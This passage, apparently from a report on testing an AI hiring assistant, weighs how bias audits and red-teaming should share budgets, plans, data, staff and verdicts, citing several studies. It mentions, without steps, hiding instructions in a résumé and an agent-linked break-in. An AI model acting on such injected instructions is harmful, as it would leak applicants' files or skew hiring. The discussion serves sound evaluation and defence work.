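A shared budget creates a different conflict. The red team could end up with most of the money because a break-in attracts more press coverage than a 3% error rate in a chat window. The reverse could happen in New York, where the law requires a bias audit of some hiring tools but no red-teaming. Competition can also reduce spending on both. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders saw security as simply avoiding mistakes and keeping up user traffic.

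The employer can protect both teams by dividing the money before anyone knows the results. It might give each team 40% and keep 20% for following up findings that one team passes to the other. The right split depends on the product. A system that can make payments probably needs more red-teaming than one that only sorts applications.

Auditors and red-teamers also need different skills. Someone who can calculate a confidence interval may not know how to hide an instruction in a résumé. Majumdar and colleagues would put several kinds of specialist on the red team, including technical staff to look for faults in the model and policy experts to look for conflicts with regulations. But specialists can't always stand in for users. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, psychologists advised the makers of a therapy chatbot, yet users were often confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot sent them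 psychological questionnaires.

The norms used in audits and red-teaming differ less than the examples of an unfair ranking and a leaked file suggest. Feffer and colleagues distinguish "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private data, which people agree are unacceptable, from "dissentive" ones, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts and how much it matters. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. AI red teams therefore often make contested judgments, and an auditor could help by writing down the norm before the red team starts.

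### A plan, data, a team or a verdict

Two teams can share a plan without sharing data, and they can share data without merging or reaching a joint verdict. None of the proposals described here compares a joint process with two separate ones, so the evidence for each kind of sharing is indirect.

The case for a shared plan is the strongest. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the developers had already tested every model in other ways, but red-teaming still revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. In the STAR comparison, the gap was in the red-teaming, where three teams spent little effort on the topics that users complained about most. An organisation that plans both tests together can notice such gaps beforehand, and planning takes little work compared with testing.

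Individual cases support sharing data, such as the comparison of records that linked the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's agents. Park and colleagues recommend that testers also record the version of any AI helpers they use. Otherwise, a company might think its product had improved when only the AI that flags failures had changed. The teams should still limit what they exchange. The red team needs to know that the hiring assistant mishandles changed surnames, but it doesn't need the names of the women affected.

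There is less reason to merge the teams. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, close contact with developers narrowed a red team's choice of attacks. Contact with auditors might do the same, though the interviews don't show that. The history of red-teaming gives another reason for some distance. Majumdar and colleagues describe a unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to challenge prevailing assumptions, and such a unit is less useful if it helped to form them. If a small employer can afford only one outside firm, it can still ask for different people to lead the audit and the attacks, and for them to work separately until the first exchange.

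A shared verdict has the least support. ARIA's scores showed how averaging can dilute a serious finding, and the four specialists in Park and colleagues' study didn't agree on which failures to look at first. A verdict also doesn't guarantee action. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suspect that internal teams may never recommend withholding a model because of conflicting interests, while outsiders who would recommend it often have no power to impose it.

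The employer does have to make a single decision about whether to use the hiring assistant. It could set two conditions before testing begins, such as a shortlisting gap that is reliably below 5 percentage points and no known way to open another applicant's file. If the assistant failed either one, the employer would keep it switched off, however well it did on the other.
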